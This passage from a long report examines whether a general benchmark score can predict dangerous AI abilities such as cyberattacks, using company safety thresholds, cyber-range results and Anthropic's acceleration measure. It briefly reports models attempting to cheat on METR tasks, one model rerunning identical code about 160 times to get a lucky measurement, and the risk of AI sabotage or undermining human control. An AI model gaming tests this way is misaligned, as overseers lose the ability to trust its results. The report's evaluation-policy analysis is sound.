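Here x₁ and x₂ are the levels of the two abilities, K₁ and K₂ are their resources, and m is how strongly each ability helps the other. If K₁ and K₂ are unrelated and vary equally from person to person, the equations give the abilities a correlation of 2m/(1 + m²). When m is 0.5, the correlation is 0.8, even though the resources are unrelated.

van der Maas and colleagues also list evidence against Thomson's theory. Closely related tests, such as repeating digits forwards and backwards, sometimes have only modest correlations, while apparently unrelated ones have high correlations, and brain damage can impair one narrow skill. Process-overlap theory, which the psychologists Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway put forward in 2016, revises Thomson's idea. It holds that many different tests call on the same processes for controlling attention, along with others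 specific to a subject, and that weakness in the shared processes limits performance on all of those tests.

Since all these mechanisms produce positive correlations and a large first factor, finding such a factor can't show that the scores have a single cause. Evidence for a cause has to come from elsewhere, such as seeing what happens when one ability changes.

### Two explanations for language models

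Epoch AI describes two explanations for the general factor among language models. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that one ability, which improves everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many independent abilities, and improving each takes separate work. Customers want all of them, so developers improve them all, and scores rise together. The general factor would then largely reflect how much money, data and computing power a developer has.

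The explanations differ most clearly in what they predict when a developer improves one ability.

| Explanation | Why scores rise together | Effect of improving one ability |
|---|---|---|
| One ability ("deep") | Every task depends on it | All scores rise |
| Overlapping abilities | Tasks share some of them | Scores rise on the tasks that use it |
| Mutual help | Abilities strengthen one another during training | Other abilities may rise later |
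| Separate work ("contingent") | Developers improve everything at once | Only the scores for that ability rise |

In a deep world, a model's general level should also predict its score on an unusual new task, whereas in a contingent world it shouldn't, unless developers have trained the model on something similar. Epoch AI suggests running this test but sees two difficulties. Outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual for a model. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which could make failures to generalize look more common than they are. The image puzzles in the previous section are one candidate for such a task. Scores on them hardly followed models' general level, but only ten models took them.

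The history of AI has examples of both worlds. AlphaGo was better than any person at Go and could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict ordinary web text and then beat specialized systems at many language tasks. Epoch AI counted Claude's strength in coding and weakness in advanced maths as slight evidence for the contingent world. Claude has since become very good at advanced maths, but that isn't evidence for either world, because Anthropic may have worked on maths specifically or the models may have become more capable in general. Developers' heavy spending on specialized training data is better evidence for the contingent world, though training on such data might also improve performance elsewhere.

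### Model size

Kearns suspected that the general factor is largely a stand-in for model size. Larger models do better at almost everything, so researchers who don't account for size may mistake its effect for general ability. The models in Kearns's data ranged from less than 1 billion to more than 140 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The 19 multiple-choice tasks included detecting sarcasm, evaluating logical formulas and keeping track of shuffled objects.

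An ordinary factor analysis produced one factor with 72% of the shared variance and the largest loading on 15 of the 19 tasks. Model size accounted for 47% of the variation in models' positions on it. Kearns then fitted a "structured capabilities model" with five abilities. Each has the form

ability = weight × log(model size) + a part that size does not explain,

and scores depend on the abilities through a logistic curve. The single large factor gave way to three, with 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. Kearns concludes that the apparent general ability was an illusion created by size.

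The results don't support that conclusion well. When Kearns used the logistic curve but left out size, the three largest factors had 41%, 37% and 14% of the shared variance, so the large factor split because of the curve, not the term for size. The tasks also remained clearly correlated after the effect of size was removed. Kearns's factors can be correlated with one another, so finding several of similar size doesn't rule out a general factor, just as separate coding and maths abilities with a correlation of 0.75 fit the same data as a general factor does.

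Kearns also compared how well different methods predict scores on a task not used to estimate the abilities. For each of the 19 tasks, Kearns estimated the abilities from the other 18, used the lowest 80% of scores on the remaining task to learn how they depended on those abilities, and then predicted the top 20%.

| Method | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities model | 1.16 |
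| Principal components | 1.47 |
| Model size alone | 3.56 |

The structured model did better than principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference isn't statistically significant, and a single task about the timing of events accounts for 70% of the difference. The two methods also treat measurement error differently, so even a clear advantage wouldn't show that including size was the reason. The large error for size alone is more informative, because it suggests that scores on other tasks carry a lot of information about a model that its size doesn't.

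A factor can also correlate with model size and still be an ability. Spearman treated age differences as something to eliminate when comparing children, which makes the comparison fairer, but older children really can do more. Similarly, it makes sense to adjust for size when judging whether one model design is better than another, but not when choosing a model to use.

### Giving every model the same training

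Models also differ in how well their training has prepared them for a particular test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argue that this may explain why some model families seem better than others, and they propose training every model on the same task-relevant data before comparing them. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied the idea to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They briefly trained each model on each benchmark's training questions, which produced 1,464 versions, and then tested each version on that benchmark's separate test questions.

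They measured agreement between two benchmarks with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that both benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average rose from 0.52 to 0.76 after the training. If there are no ties, two benchmarks agreed on average on about 76% of model pairs before the training and 88% after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

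| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement between benchmarks (tau) | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Agreement between the two maths benchmarks (tau) | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| First component's share, all models | 70% | 86% |
| First component's share, Qwen models only | 74% | 93% |

Much of the original disagreement therefore came from unequal preparation. The result also counts against the purely contingent explanation, that models did well on many tests only because their developers had prepared them for each one. If that were true, giving every model the same preparation should have weakened the agreement between tests, but the agreement became stronger. The models must differ in something more general that affects how well they do after training.

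That difference seems to exist before the extra training. Zhang and colleagues measured how well each model predicted new text from Wikipedia, a question-and-answer site and scientific papers, all written after the models' release. Among models not yet trained to follow instructions, the rankings on this measure agreed closely with the later benchmark rankings, with an average tau of 0.78. Models whose original training used more computing power also tended to score higher on the first component.

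The 86% may overstate how general this difference is, because the models range so widely, from 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues also left out six benchmarks with anomalies in training, such as no improvement in more than a fifth of the models. Most of the remaining benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, so the result may not extend to long software projects. It also may not extend to the largest current models, many of which outsiders can't easily train.

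Many newer benchmarks have no training questions. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) presents a method that doesn't need them. The method made the rankings on two maths benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, much more similar.

Zhang and colleagues say their measure reflects a model's potential, and they don't intend it to replace ordinary testing. Potential matters to a company that plans to train a model on its own documents, while current performance, including the effects of uneven preparation, matters to someone who will use a chatbot as it is.

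### Differences between models and the inside of one model

A general factor describes differences between models, so it needn't correspond to anything inside a single model. Across cities, the numbers of bakeries, dentists and bus stops are correlated because they all grow with population, but no city has a single department that produces all three. Conversely, if every model had an identical component that all its answers depended on, removing it would ruin every score, but it would add nothing to the correlations because it doesn't vary between models.

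Psychology has the same gap between two kinds of question. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) note in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* that research on how thinking works and research on how people differ have long been separate fields, and they call for models of the mechanisms that would explain the differences. Researchers who study language models have an advantage because they can alter a model's internal workings and test it again. Kearns suggests such experiments to find out whether an ability causes a set of scores.

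The general factor can also change when the set of models changes. Suppose coding and maths scores correlate at 0.8 among 100 general-purpose models, and 100 specialists then join the set. Half of the specialists are 0.9 standard deviations above the general-purpose average in coding and 0.9 below it in maths, and the other half are the reverse. The correlation across all 200 models is almost zero, and the first component's share of the variance drops from 90% to about 50%, although none of the original models has changed.

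Spearman met this problem in 1904. Correlations between academic subjects were lower among students at Columbia University than among schoolchildren, and they fitted the hierarchy less well. Spearman argued that university students concentrate on the subjects that suit their plans, so a university is the wrong place to look for natural links between abilities. This may be true, but it means that the evidence for a general factor depended on choosing people who had not yet specialized. If AI developers specialize more, a general score fitted to earlier models will become a poorer guide to new ones.

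### Profiles of abilities matched to tasks

The main alternative to a general score is a profile of abilities that researchers define in advance. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) provides rubrics for 18 kinds of demand a question can make. Eleven are cognitive, such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five are branches of knowledge. The last two are how unusual the question is and how much work it takes. A language model uses the rubrics to rate each question on each demand, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. In one kind of puzzle, someone moves a marble while a girl is away, and the solver must say where she will look for it. Such a puzzle may rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

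The researchers rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, producing 289,944 ratings, and called the collection ADeLe (annotated demand levels). They profile a model by plotting its success rate against each kind of demand and estimating an ability from each curve. Adding other models to the study doesn't change a model's profile, so this method avoids the problem with the specialists above.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the method with a system whose four abilities are 1, 2, 4 and 2 and a question whose demands on those abilities are 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system should fail because its second ability is 2 and the question demands 4. Averages would suggest the opposite, since the system's average ability is 2.25 and the question's average demand is 1.25. The average is misleading here because it lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another.

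The amount of work in a question has its own scale because extra work can make a test harder without requiring more skill. If a model gets 95% of simple sums right and its errors are independent, it will get ten in a row right about 60% of the time. A benchmark that marks the ten sums as one question would make the model look much worse at arithmetic than it is.

Across 15 language models, knowledge depended mostly on model size, while training models to reason step by step improved their logical and quantitative reasoning and their understanding of other minds. Developers can therefore raise some abilities more than others, which a single underlying ability doesn't explain. But this training improved several abilities at once, so they aren't fully separate.

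Zhou and colleagues also trained predictors, called assessors, to estimate from a question's ratings whether a particular model will answer it correctly. These did better than predictors based on numerical representations of the question's text or on fine-tuned language models, especially on new tasks and benchmarks. A benchmark average, such as DeepSeek-R1's 79.8% on a maths competition, can't show which problems a model will get wrong. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses the same ratings to estimate the risk of failure before a model answers.

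Better predictions don't prove that models have these 18 abilities. Zhou and colleagues expect much of the predictability to come from how unusual a question is, how much work it contains and how easy it is to guess, which their predictors also use. The method also takes more work than looking up an overall score. People have to write the rubrics and check the ratings, a language model has to rate every question, and each new model has to answer the test questions before anyone can profile it or train a predictor for it. A smaller version of ADeLe reduces this work by leaving out most questions with redundant demands, and the researchers report consistent results with it.

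## Capability levels: whether a general score can stand in for a dangerous ability

Testing a model for dangerous abilities is slow and expensive. It takes specialists in virology or network security, and sometimes trials with human volunteers. A general score such as the Epoch index is already public for most leading models. If it tracked dangerous abilities closely enough, a company or regulator could use it to tell when a model has reached a capability threshold, the level at which it needs stronger safeguards.

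### How companies and laws set thresholds

AI companies mostly set a separate threshold for each kind of danger. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in April has four thresholds, none of them for cyberattacks. Two cover chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one if it can help stronger groups, such as expert-backed teams, cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The third threshold covers sabotage by AI systems themselves. The fourth covers models that could replace or greatly accelerate large teams of top researchers, though for now Anthropic tests this only for AI research. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists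 and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation doubles the speed of AI progress.

Some of these thresholds depend on how a model is used as well as on the model itself. The one for sabotage applies only if people rely heavily on a model and give it wide access to sensitive systems. The same model could meet the threshold inside an AI company but not on a laptop, and no test score would show the difference.

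OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels for each danger. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. The framework's main categories, as The Decoder lists them, are biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control as well as for cyberattacks and weapons. The Preparedness Framework's categories may change, because OpenAI is rewriting that framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its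 safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework defines them for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. It also sets out an approach to models that might undermine human control.

Two prominent laws start instead from a single number, the amount of computing used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. Its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can add models below that threshold, and a developer can argue that a model above it poses no such risk. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained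 with more than 10^26 operations. It puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, including any thresholds they use. Both laws use the compute figure to decide who must look for dangerous abilities, not whether a model has them.

Compute suits that purpose because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and a poor choice of test questions can't distort it. But it measures what went into a model, and the amount needed for a given level of ability falls as methods improve. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) found that GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra, a model about ten weeks older, at around 15% of the cost per task. That is the cost of running the models rather than training them, but training costs have fallen for similar reasons.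 A general score avoids this problem because it measures results, though they may not be the results that matter for a dangerous ability.

### Dangerous abilities do rise with general ability

The case for using a general score depends on the claims that dangerous abilities rise with general ability, that the two are closely correlated, and that they will remain so in future models.

There is good evidence that dangerous abilities rise with general capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured general capability as the first principal component of dozens of models' results on ordinary benchmarks, then compared it with the models' results on safety benchmarks. Many of the safety benchmarks mostly measured general capability. The researchers criticized this because it could let a developer present ordinary progress as progress in safety. But they also found that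 knowledge useful for building weapons rose with general capability, and a trigger based on a general score depends on that relationship. The models are now old, and the test of weapons knowledge was multiple-choice, so it didn't show that a model could guide anyone through an attack.

More recently, the UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, has measured how well they carry out cyberattacks on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model must break into by itself. In tests of models released up to early 2026, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps on one range. Claude Opus 4.6, released a year and a half later, averaged 9.8 with the same budget. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports the institute's view that this ability increasingly arises as a by-product of general gains in autonomy and programming.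 This explanation is plausible because few developers would have set out to teach a model to attack company networks.

But a developer can weaken the link between a general score and a dangerous ability by removing texts on dangerous pathogens from a model's training data, or strengthen it by training the model heavily on security work. A larger budget of tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) can also improve a model's results without changing its general score. With up to ten times as many tokens, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps on the same range, according to the AI Security Institute.

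### How close the two would have to be

Suppose that, across models, general scores and one dangerous ability both follow a normal distribution and have a correlation of 0.8. Measure each in standard deviations from its mean, and put the danger line at 1. For a model with a general score of g, the dangerous ability then has an expected value of 0.8 × g and a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6, so

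P(model is over the line) = P(Z > (1 − 0.8 × g) / 0.6),

where Z is a standard normal variable.

A model whose general score is half a standard deviation above the mean has an expected dangerous ability of 0.4. That is 0.6 below the threshold, which is one standard deviation of the spread around the expected value, so the model has a 16% chance of crossing it.

That is also the share of all models over the line, so the general score does not change the estimate for this model. The score raises the model's expected ability, which makes danger more likely, but it also narrows the range of plausible values, which makes danger less likely, and here the two effects cancel. With a correlation of 0.8, the general score is informative for models far from the line but least helpful in the region where a regulator would most want it.

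A regulator could treat every model above a chosen general score as dangerous and every model below it as safe. This cut-off need not be at the same level as the danger line. The next table shows the results for 1,000 such models, about 159 of which are dangerous.

| Cut-off on general score | Chance that a model at the cut-off is dangerous | Dangerous models missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
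| 1 | 37% | 61 | 61 |
| 0.5 | 16% | 24 | 173 |
| 0 | 5% | 6 | 347 |
| −0.5 | 1% | 1 | 534 |

A cut-off at the danger line misses nearly four dangerous models in ten. Lowering it adds a safety margin, which catches most of them but also flags more and more harmless models. The right margin depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If missing a dangerous model is M times as bad as a false alarm, any model whose chance of being dangerous is above 1/(1 + M) is worth flagging. A model with a 16% chance of being dangerous is worth flagging once a miss is a little over five times as bad. If a miss is 99 times as bad, a reasonable ratio for a weapon that could kill millions, the cut-off drops to half a standard deviation below the mean and flags more than two-thirds of all models.

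A higher correlation would reduce the chance that the model in the example is over the line. At a correlation of 0.95, the chance would be about 5%, and getting it below 1% would require a correlation of about 0.98. Benchmarks in the Epoch index have rank correlations with it of 0.46 to 0.96, so it would be surprising if a test of bomb-making or hacking, which isn't in the index, had a higher one.

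Correlations from published studies also make the method look more useful for threshold decisions than it is. The studies usually cover everything from tiny models to the best ones, while a threshold decision concerns a handful of leading models with similar scores. A correlation of 0.8 over the full range falls to about 0.4 in a group whose general scores vary only a third as much, even though the prediction errors are no larger.

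Versions of a single model can differ in which dangerous tasks they do well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes tests of several snapshots from different points in its training. Some did better on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests, and others on cyber or autonomy tests. Anthropic therefore took the highest score that any snapshot reached on each test, which provided a safety margin that averaging the scores into a single number would have removed.

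### Whether the relation holds for the next model

A regulator would fit a trigger to data from old models and apply it to new ones. The new models usually have higher general scores than any model in the data, and their developers may have trained them in new ways.

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* (December 2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on "capture-the-flag" exercises in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a version for long programming jobs, scored 76% in November. In these exercises, a model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable program and retrieve a hidden string of text. Axios gives the same figures in *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). The odds of success rose almost ninefold in three months. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, that would take a rise of about 21 points on the Epoch index, more than the whole distance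 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. The exercises may have a steeper slope, but someone who looked only at a general score would still not have predicted a change of this size between two versions of GPT-5.

OpenAI responded by announcing that it would plan for and evaluate each new model as though it could reach the High level in cybersecurity, instead of waiting for results to show that it had.

The AI Security Institute makes a similar point about models whose weights anyone can download. In its internal tests in 2025, these models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models at cyberattacks, and the gap has since narrowed. But the institute warns that this record doesn't show whether they will repeat the more recent jumps by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A trend that gives reasonable forecasts while progress is smooth is a much weaker guide when the latest models have just departed from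 it.

### A test that one model always failed and another always passed

The hardest case for a general trigger comes from December 2026. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes results on a new cyber range that simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no planted way in. The aim, according to the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), was to test whether a model could find and exploit an attack path on a network that experts had designed to be secure.

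GPT-5.6 Sol, released in the summer, failed every time. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports a median cost per success of $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

The task was easier than a real attack. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than intended, though it didn't give them login details. These conditions limit what the result shows about real companies, but they don't explain why one model always failed and another always succeeded.

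Their general scores were close, with Lee putting GPT-6 Astra at 166 on the Epoch index and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. With a slope of 0.1, a four-point lead multiplies the odds of success by 1.5, so Astra should score 60% on a test where Sol scored 50%. Astra's eleven successes in eleven runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 76%. Even on the generous assumption that Sol was unlucky and its true rate was 20%, going from 20% to 76% in four points would take a slope of more than 0.6. That is about three times the slope of ARC-AGI, the steeper of the two benchmarks that Epoch AI uses as examples.

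A long attack can turn a small improvement into a large one, because every step has to work. If an attack has 32 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it finishes about 3% of its attempts. Multiplying the odds of success on each step by 1.5 raises that to 10%, and using ARC-AGI's slope raises it to 22%. This calculation ignores a model's ability to recover from mistakes, but it suggests that compounding explains only part of the jump. The institute also found that both Astra models treated the network as an open research problem, forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools, which it had not seen a model do on its ranges before. This new way of working could easily matter more in an attack on an unfamiliar network than in most of the tests behind an index.

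Other general measures were no more helpful. Artificial Analysis builds its own index from a different set of benchmarks. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* repeats an early description of Astra as performing about as well as Sol on this index, at a higher price. By 9 September, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave Astra a score of 53, six points above Sol. The later figure looks right, because Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) put another model five points above GPT-5.6 Sol and one below Astra. But anyone who relied on the index in the first days after Astra's release would have seen no reason for concern. Astra also did worse than Sol on one component of the index, a test of paid work across 44 occupations.

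METR's time horizon for Sol was too uncertain to use. METR (2026) estimated about 11 hours (95% interval 5 to 40 hours) when it counted Sol's attempts to cheat as failures, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. The higher estimate is far beyond what METR thinks its tasks can measure.

Hacking tests showed a much larger difference. Irregular, an AI security company, tested both models' ability to find flaws in real software and hardware (FrontierCyber) and to carry out whole attacks (CyScenarioBench). The last column of the table is calculated from the success rates in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

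| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% | × 10.5 |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% | × 2.4 |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% | × 3.1 |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% | × 3.9 |

A four-point lead on the Epoch index multiplies the odds of success by 1.5 with a slope of 0.1, and by 2.3 with ARC-AGI's slope. Astra's odds rose by more than that on every row. It improved at hacking by more than its general score implied, so detecting the full improvement required a test of hacking.

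*OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold* (Tarre, 2026) reported on 11 August that OpenAI's preliminary tests could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability for Astra. The company's earlier models had been rated High. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. The warning came three months before the Zero Energy results, and before anyone outside OpenAI had a general score for the model.

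The general score did put the models in the right order. The model that failed had the lowest score of the three, and GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored five points above GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index, was the cheapest attacker. Thesis9 notes that OpenAI also rates GPT-6.2 Sol as Critical, and that model is level with GPT-6 Astra on the same index. A regulatory threshold of 165 on the Epoch index would have separated Sol from Astra.

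But only someone who already knew the result could have chosen 165 as the threshold. Scores also change after a model's release. Epoch AI revised Claude Fable 5.1's score from 164 to 166, which would have moved it past the threshold even though the model itself hadn't changed. Scores on the Artificial Analysis index shifted more. Astra scored 53 in September, and by November a model with 57 was "on par" with it.

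A better experiment would be to run Zero Energy on models with nearly the same general score as Astra, such as GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Fable 5.1. The general score would look like a much better guide than these calculations suggest if they all solved it, but there would be nearly decisive evidence against it if some of them always failed. The institute plans to test models from other companies but has no such comparison yet.

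### Deciding when to test is easier than declaring a model safe

Using a high score only to require that specialists run the full set of tests is much less risky than using a low score to let a model skip those tests and go on sale. A false alarm wastes some of the specialists' time, but wrongly exempting a model could make a dangerous one available to anyone who wants it.

A correlation of 0.8 is probably good enough to decide when to test. With a cut-off at the mean, half of the models in the example would need testing, and only 6 of the 159 dangerous ones would go untested. Companies have used triggers of this sort. Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for a full assessment when a model had four times the "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) of the last one assessed, or when six months of further training and other improvements had accumulated. The first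 version of Google DeepMind's framework, also from 2024, aimed for new tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. The second condition in each is sensible because further training can add a specific skill without changing a general measure much.

Zero Energy supports this use. A four-point rise on the Epoch index would have been a good reason to test Astra for hacking, even though it did not indicate what the test would find. A regulator could also require a test whenever a model's scores on programming benchmarks jump, it gets new tools, or its budget per task becomes much larger.

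Declaring a model safe is harder, and even a model's failure on a test in the right domain doesn't fully justify it. The AI Security Institute notes that Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different prompts, and regards its results as "a floor, not a ceiling". Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also reports that Sol solved 19 of 197 FrontierCyber challenges and 7 of 11 long attack scenarios at least once, and that it found and exploited serious unknown flaws in several real systems. Someone who knew only that Sol had never broken into the institute's network would have been too optimistic about its safety.

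Counting the steps a model completes in an attack gives earlier warning than recording only whether it finishes. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the institute's 32-step range, in 3 of its 10 attempts. The ability seems to appear suddenly if only completed attacks are counted, but Opus 4.6, the next best model, had already averaged 16 steps, compared with 22 for Mythos. A safety margin like the one in the table is much easier to set on this scale than on a general index, because the distance to the danger line is measured in attack steps.

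Anthropic's current policy calls for a strong argument that the risk is low, rather than relying on fixed test scores. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. A general score can be part of such an argument, and for a small model far behind the leaders, it might be most of the argument. In the worked example, a model two standard deviations below the mean would have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of crossing the line if the normal distribution held that far out, but it may not. A small model trained specifically on virology or hacking could cross the line even though a normal distribution fitted to general-purpose models would put the chance near zero.

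### Inferring safety from earlier models

When tests no longer give clear results, developers often reason that a new model probably isn't dangerous because it is only a little better than the last one, which wasn't dangerous.

When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it had to decide whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It had chosen benchmark scores below which it could rule this out, and Opus 4.5 roughly reached them. So Anthropic also drew on its staff's impressions and on a survey of 18 heavy users, none of whom thought the model could do the job. On most biological weapons tests, the model did as well as its predecessors or slightly better. In a trial with human participants, it was considerably more helpful than its predecessors, but the participants' plans still contained errors that would have made them fail.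 Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.5 was below both thresholds, but conceded that the case on biological weapons was less clear than it would have liked.

Testing the previous model for a specific dangerous ability, such as hacking, gives better evidence about the next model than a general score does, because much of what makes a model unusually strong or weak in that area carries over to its successor. If the new model was trained similarly and scores only slightly higher overall, a sudden jump in one ability would be somewhat surprising.

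Critics object that this relies too much on trust. An outsider who reads that a model is a small step from its predecessor has to assume that the developer didn't greatly increase the scale of training or change its methods, and developers rarely publish enough to check. When most of the tests are near their maximum scores, the conclusion depends almost entirely on the trend. A survey of staff is also weak evidence. It would be a serious warning if even a quarter of experienced users thought that a model could replace a junior researcher, but the majority answer would still be no.

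A small gain from one model to the next can mislead people about the gain that follows. Irregular found GPT-5.6 Sol only slightly stronger at hacking than GPT-5.5. Anyone projecting from that result would have expected another small gain, but the next step, Astra, was larger.

Small gains in the general score also add up. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, suppose each new model's general score is 0.2 standard deviations above the last one's, starting from the mean. The chance that a model is over the danger line rises from 5% to 8%, 13%, 19%, 27% and then 37%. No release looks much riskier than the one before, but after five the risk has grown more than sevenfold. A developer can avoid overlooking this growth by comparing each new model with the last one that specialists tested thoroughly, however many releases ago that was.

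Anthropic found another way around the problem for its automated research threshold. After Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that clearly exceeds Opus 4.5's capabilities. Each report must meet the standard that would apply if the model had reached the threshold. General ability determines when a report is due, so Anthropic doesn't have to decide whether a model is just above or just below the line.

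## Rates of progress: using one index to detect accelerating AI research

A general score is a poor guide to any single dangerous ability, but one of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI progress in general. A model meets it if automating research doubles the speed of that progress. Anthropic worries about a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up the work that produces better AI systems. If progress doubled in speed, a general index plotted against release dates would rise twice as steeply.

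Anthropic began measuring this slope in April 2026, when its older tests had stopped being useful because Claude Mythos Preview passed nearly all of them. Those tests were research tasks, such as making a program that trains a language model run faster, and Anthropic treated failure as a sign that a model couldn't greatly accelerate research. In the model's system card, the report on its tests, Anthropic describes the slope as another "rule-out measure". AI can't be speeding up general progress much if that progress hasn't accelerated, but an acceleration would still need to be explained.

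### How Anthropic measured the slope

Anthropic built a version of the Epoch index, called AECI, by combining Epoch AI's public scores with its own. The fit covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Only a few models and benchmarks link the two sets, so AECI scores aren't comparable with public ones. To check for acceleration, Anthropic uses the best-scoring setting of each Claude model and ignores models that didn't set a new record. It fits one straight line up to a chosen model and another from that model on, then divides the second slope by the first.

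Anthropic tried placing the bend at each of the three models before Mythos Preview and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3. The table shows the two extremes, with slopes in index points per year.

| Bend placed at | Earlier slope | Later slope | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

The ratio varies this much because the later line depends on very few models. When the bend is at Opus 4.6, the only newer model is Mythos Preview, which came two months later. If its score were 3 points too high, the later slope would be 18 points a year too steep, which is more than the earlier slope itself. Errors of that size are plausible. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro an interval from 151.5 to 158.4 on the public index, and Mythos Preview is harder to place than most models because most of Anthropic's benchmarks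 are too easy for it.

Later releases didn't settle the matter. Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was about 1 point above the trend line through the Claude models up to Opus 4.6, whereas Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. Anthropic (2026) concluded in May that Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview either. Only models that set a record count towards the slope, so both Opus models are excluded. This rule makes sense for tracking the best available model, but it means that Opus models returning to the old trend can't lower the ratio.

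### From the index to capability

A rise in the index shows faster progress on the benchmarks behind it. Anthropic calls the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty, because a different reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. Ho and colleagues measured this sensitivity by dropping random benchmarks from their data and refitting the index 100 times. The estimated rate of progress ranged from 0.43 to 0.64 units a year, with a median of 0.54. These rates cover several years, so a slope fitted to a few months of releases would probably vary more.

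Acceleration in AI capability may show up on some tests but not others. Epoch AI looked for it in four measures of capability and found that a single straight line best fit one of them, an index built from WeirdML's unusual machine-learning problems. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't focused their recent training on such conditions. If so, part of the acceleration on the other measures reflects what developers chose to train models for.

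Benchmarks also favour tasks with clear answers, which much research lacks. Anthropic's staff said Mythos Preview's main weaknesses included managing ambiguous week-long tasks, judging what is worth doing, and checking results. In one case, after speeding up a program, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeating identical code to try to get a lucky measurement. A model with these weaknesses can score much better on benchmarks without becoming much better at research. The ratio also assumes that index points are equal units, so a different scale that fits the same scores could make the bend sharper or remove it.

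### From a bend to a real acceleration

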